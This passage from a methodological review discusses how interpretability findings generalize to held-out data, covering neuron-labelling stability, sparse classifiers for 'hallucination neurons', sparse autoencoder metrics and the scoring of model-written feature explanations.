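They applied the procedure to two labelling methods. Network Dissection compares activations with images that people have annotated, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text. The table shows how often a unit received its most frequent label and how many concepts were needed to cover 90 per cent of runs, both averaged over units.

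| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2%, 2.08 concepts | 66.9%, 3.11 concepts |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3%, 1.34 concepts | 51.2%, 5.93 concepts |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8%, 6.99 concepts | 53.7%, 5.61 concepts |

In ConvNeXt-Base, a unit's most common Network Dissection label was assigned in little more than a quarter of bootstrap runs. If such a unit gets different labels on training and held-out data, that is little evidence of overfitting. A fairer comparison would run the bootstrap on both data sets. A unit labelled "signage" in 90 of 100 runs on training images but only 30 of 100 on held-out images would be a much clearer failure to generalize.

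The paper also guarantees that the set contains the right concept, provided that concept is on the list and beats every other one by a fixed margin, which is doubtful for units that respond to several things. The calculation treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same images, so an unlucky original sample could skew most of them. The formulas in the main text and the appendix also disagree, so the guarantee's exact probability is unreliable. The counts are still a useful measure of stability.

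### Choosing units with a sparse classifier

Research on "hallucination neurons" starts with a behaviour and looks for units that predict it. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked language models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each answer, they measured how much every neuron contributed to its layer's output, then trained a linear classifier on these measurements to recognise the wrong answers. An L1 penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights were the hallucination neurons, and they made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

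Gao and colleagues also tested the classifiers on data not used to fit them. They used single answers, without filtering out questions that a model sometimes got right, and added two other question collections, one of them biomedical (BioASQ). In Mistral 7B, the classifier correctly judged 78.4 per cent of TriviaQA answers and 75.5 per cent of biomedical ones, compared with 61.7 and 59.4 per cent for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Classifiers using the selected neurons were more accurate than those using random ones in all six models on all three collections, and in five of the six on questions about things that don't exist. This is good evidence that the classifiers learned something that holds on new questions.

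It is weaker evidence that these particular neurons are special. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine). They tested whether a classifier trained on one dataset worked on another, and whether the separate searches selected the same neurons.

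| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Neurons selected for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 0.868 | 4 |
| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 0.626 | 4 |
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 0.721 | 1 |
| NQ-Open | TriviaQA | 0.684 | 1 |
| BioASQ | NQ-Open | 0.646 | 0 |
| NQ-Open | BioASQ | 0.809 | 0 |

Every classifier did better than chance on the other collections. The one trained on NQ-Open reached 0.809 on the biomedical questions, even though the two searches had no neurons in common.

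The L1 penalty explains how this can happen. If two neurons have nearly the same activations, the classifier needs only one of them, and a small change in the data can determine which one it selects. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three collections, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier left out.

The selected neurons change even when the collection stays the same. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the examples within each collection, the average Jaccard overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either selection) was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. The overlap between TriviaQA and BioASQ was 0.29. Because selections vary this much within a collection, a good part of the disagreement between collections comes from the selection method. The within-collection overlaps may overstate the method's stability,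 because two resamples share many of the same examples.

A classifier can also have a high AUROC on new data and still label answers poorly. The classifier trained on NQ-Open had a balanced accuracy of only 0.54 on BioASQ, where 0.50 is chance. It usually gave wrong answers higher scores than correct ones, but the cut-off that separated them on NQ-Open worked poorly on BioASQ. Setting a new cut-off would require some labelled biomedical answers.

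Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, reached a more negative conclusion after testing five models on six kinds of task. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on held-out examples of the task they were trained on, but only 0.563 on other tasks. In one model, a classifier trained to spot insecure code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements, so it usually rated correct answers as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones.

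Vaddi and Vaddi's results probably differ from those of the other two studies because their shift was larger. Gao et al. and Cavus et al. moved between collections of factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi moved between factual questions, sentiment labels, legal multiple choice and code inspection. A model that answers "insecure" too often makes most of its mistakes when it gives that answer. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting that answer, which wouldn't help on another task. The results are still a strong warning against calling a set of neurons a general hallucination detector after testing it on one type of question.

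Each of these claims has to be tested on new data. To test the predictions, the investigator should freeze the classifier, including its cut-off, and run it on new examples. To test the choice of neurons, the investigator has to repeat the whole selection on a separate sample and compare the lists. Scores for individual selected neurons should also come from new examples, because regression to the mean will make them lower than in the data used for selection.

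### Sparse autoencoders on training and unseen text

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on the activations of a model they want to study. It rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from the few active features. Researchers call the learned features a dictionary and hope they are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

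Text that is new to the autoencoder may still have been in the language model's training data. A test of the dictionary should run the same frozen autoencoder on text it was trained on and on unseen text from the same collection, then compare the results. A test of whether the language model's own memorisation affects the features also requires that the unseen text be absent from the model's training data, which outsiders usually can't confirm.

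L0, the average number of active features per input, measures a dictionary's population sparsity. In some designs, such as TopK autoencoders, it can't reveal a gap between training and held-out data because the autoencoder keeps the same number of features for every input. Reconstruction error should therefore be reported alongside L0. If an autoencoder keeps 60 features per input on both sets but leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained on training text and 26 per cent on new text, it has overfitted or the texts differ.

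A dictionary with good sparsity and reconstruction on unseen data isn't necessarily useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports L0 and unexplained variance on validation data for dictionaries built from ordinary and fine-tuned language models. On average, the fine-tuned models' dictionaries were much better on both measures, but the ordinary models' dictionaries were far better at detecting machine-written text.

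Feature frequency, the share of tokens on which a feature is active, gives one value per feature, so a plot can compare training and held-out values against the identity line. Logarithmic axes work best because frequencies vary widely. Measuring rare features takes a lot of text, as it did for the least active units in T5. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 would have a 37 per cent chance of never appearing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts a feature as dead if it never activates on the evaluation set, so the numbers of dead features in training and unseen samples are comparable only if the samples are the same size.

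A feature can also stop activating because the text comes from a different source. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that responds to the English phrase "living room" but not to its French translation. Its activation frequency could match on two samples of English text and still fall to zero in French. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones and found that they transferred inconsistently between data sets. The performance of classifiers trained on the model's ordinary activations also varied a lot on new data sets, so the problem isn't unique to sparse autoencoders.

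The gap between training text and unseen text from the same source is probably small in many dictionaries because of how researchers train them. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used each selected activation only once, so the autoencoders had little opportunity to memorise it. They trained autoencoders on 5 to 500 million tokens, and the smallest amount gave reconstructions only modestly worse than the largest.

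The features themselves needed much more data to stabilise. For one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the version trained on 500 million, compared with 29 per cent of those learned from 50 million. As with the hallucination classifiers, a dictionary can work well on new text even though another training run would have produced mostly different features. More data may not remove all the differences, since earlier research cited by Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts also learn substantially different features.

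None of these studies reports L0, feature frequency or explanation scores on both an autoencoder's training text and unseen text from the same source. A small gap between the two is therefore an inference from how the autoencoder is trained, and it still needs to be measured directly.

### Scoring written explanations

Researchers often ask a language model to describe a feature, then test the description on other text. In *SAEBench* (2025), a model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a description. Another model uses the description to predict which of 14 test passages activate the feature. Ten of these passages are random, two are the ones that activate the feature most strongly, and two are sampled in proportion to activation.

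With 14 passages, one different prediction changes a label's score by 0.07, and the formula allows an error of up to 0.36 at 95 per cent confidence. For an average over 1,000 features, the bound is about 0.01 if their errors are independent. The average may therefore change very little on new text even when the scores of individual features are mostly noise.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found this pattern. They scored about 250 features on the Pile, the text collection that matches the autoencoder's training data, and on C4 (general web text), Wikipedia and computer code. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average score for predicting which passages activate a feature stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. The average score for predicting the strength of activation on each token varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705.

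Individual features did not keep their scores across the four collections. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every feature scores the same on all four and near 0 if the scores barely agree, was 0.15 for predicting passages and 0.03 for predicting strength. The values were about as low, at 0.18 and −0.02, when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection, so the measurement is too noisy to show how much a change of source matters for each feature.

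The choice of examples seems to cause most of the noise. When the researchers kept the same examples and reworded only the explanations, the correlations rose to 0.82 and 0.86. A useful comparison of training and unseen text would therefore score each explanation on many separate samples from both. The limits of agreement between two training samples would show how large a feature's gap between training and unseen text has to be to exceed the noise.

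Another test is to write new text based on the explanation and see whether it activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tried this with a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, described as web development instructions. Texts based on that description didn't activate the feature at all, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. This example was chosen to show the strengths of the paper's own method, so it doesn't indicate how often published descriptions fail. It does show why an explanation should be tested on text beyond the passages it came from, since those passages could all be about web development even if the feature responds only to Dart.
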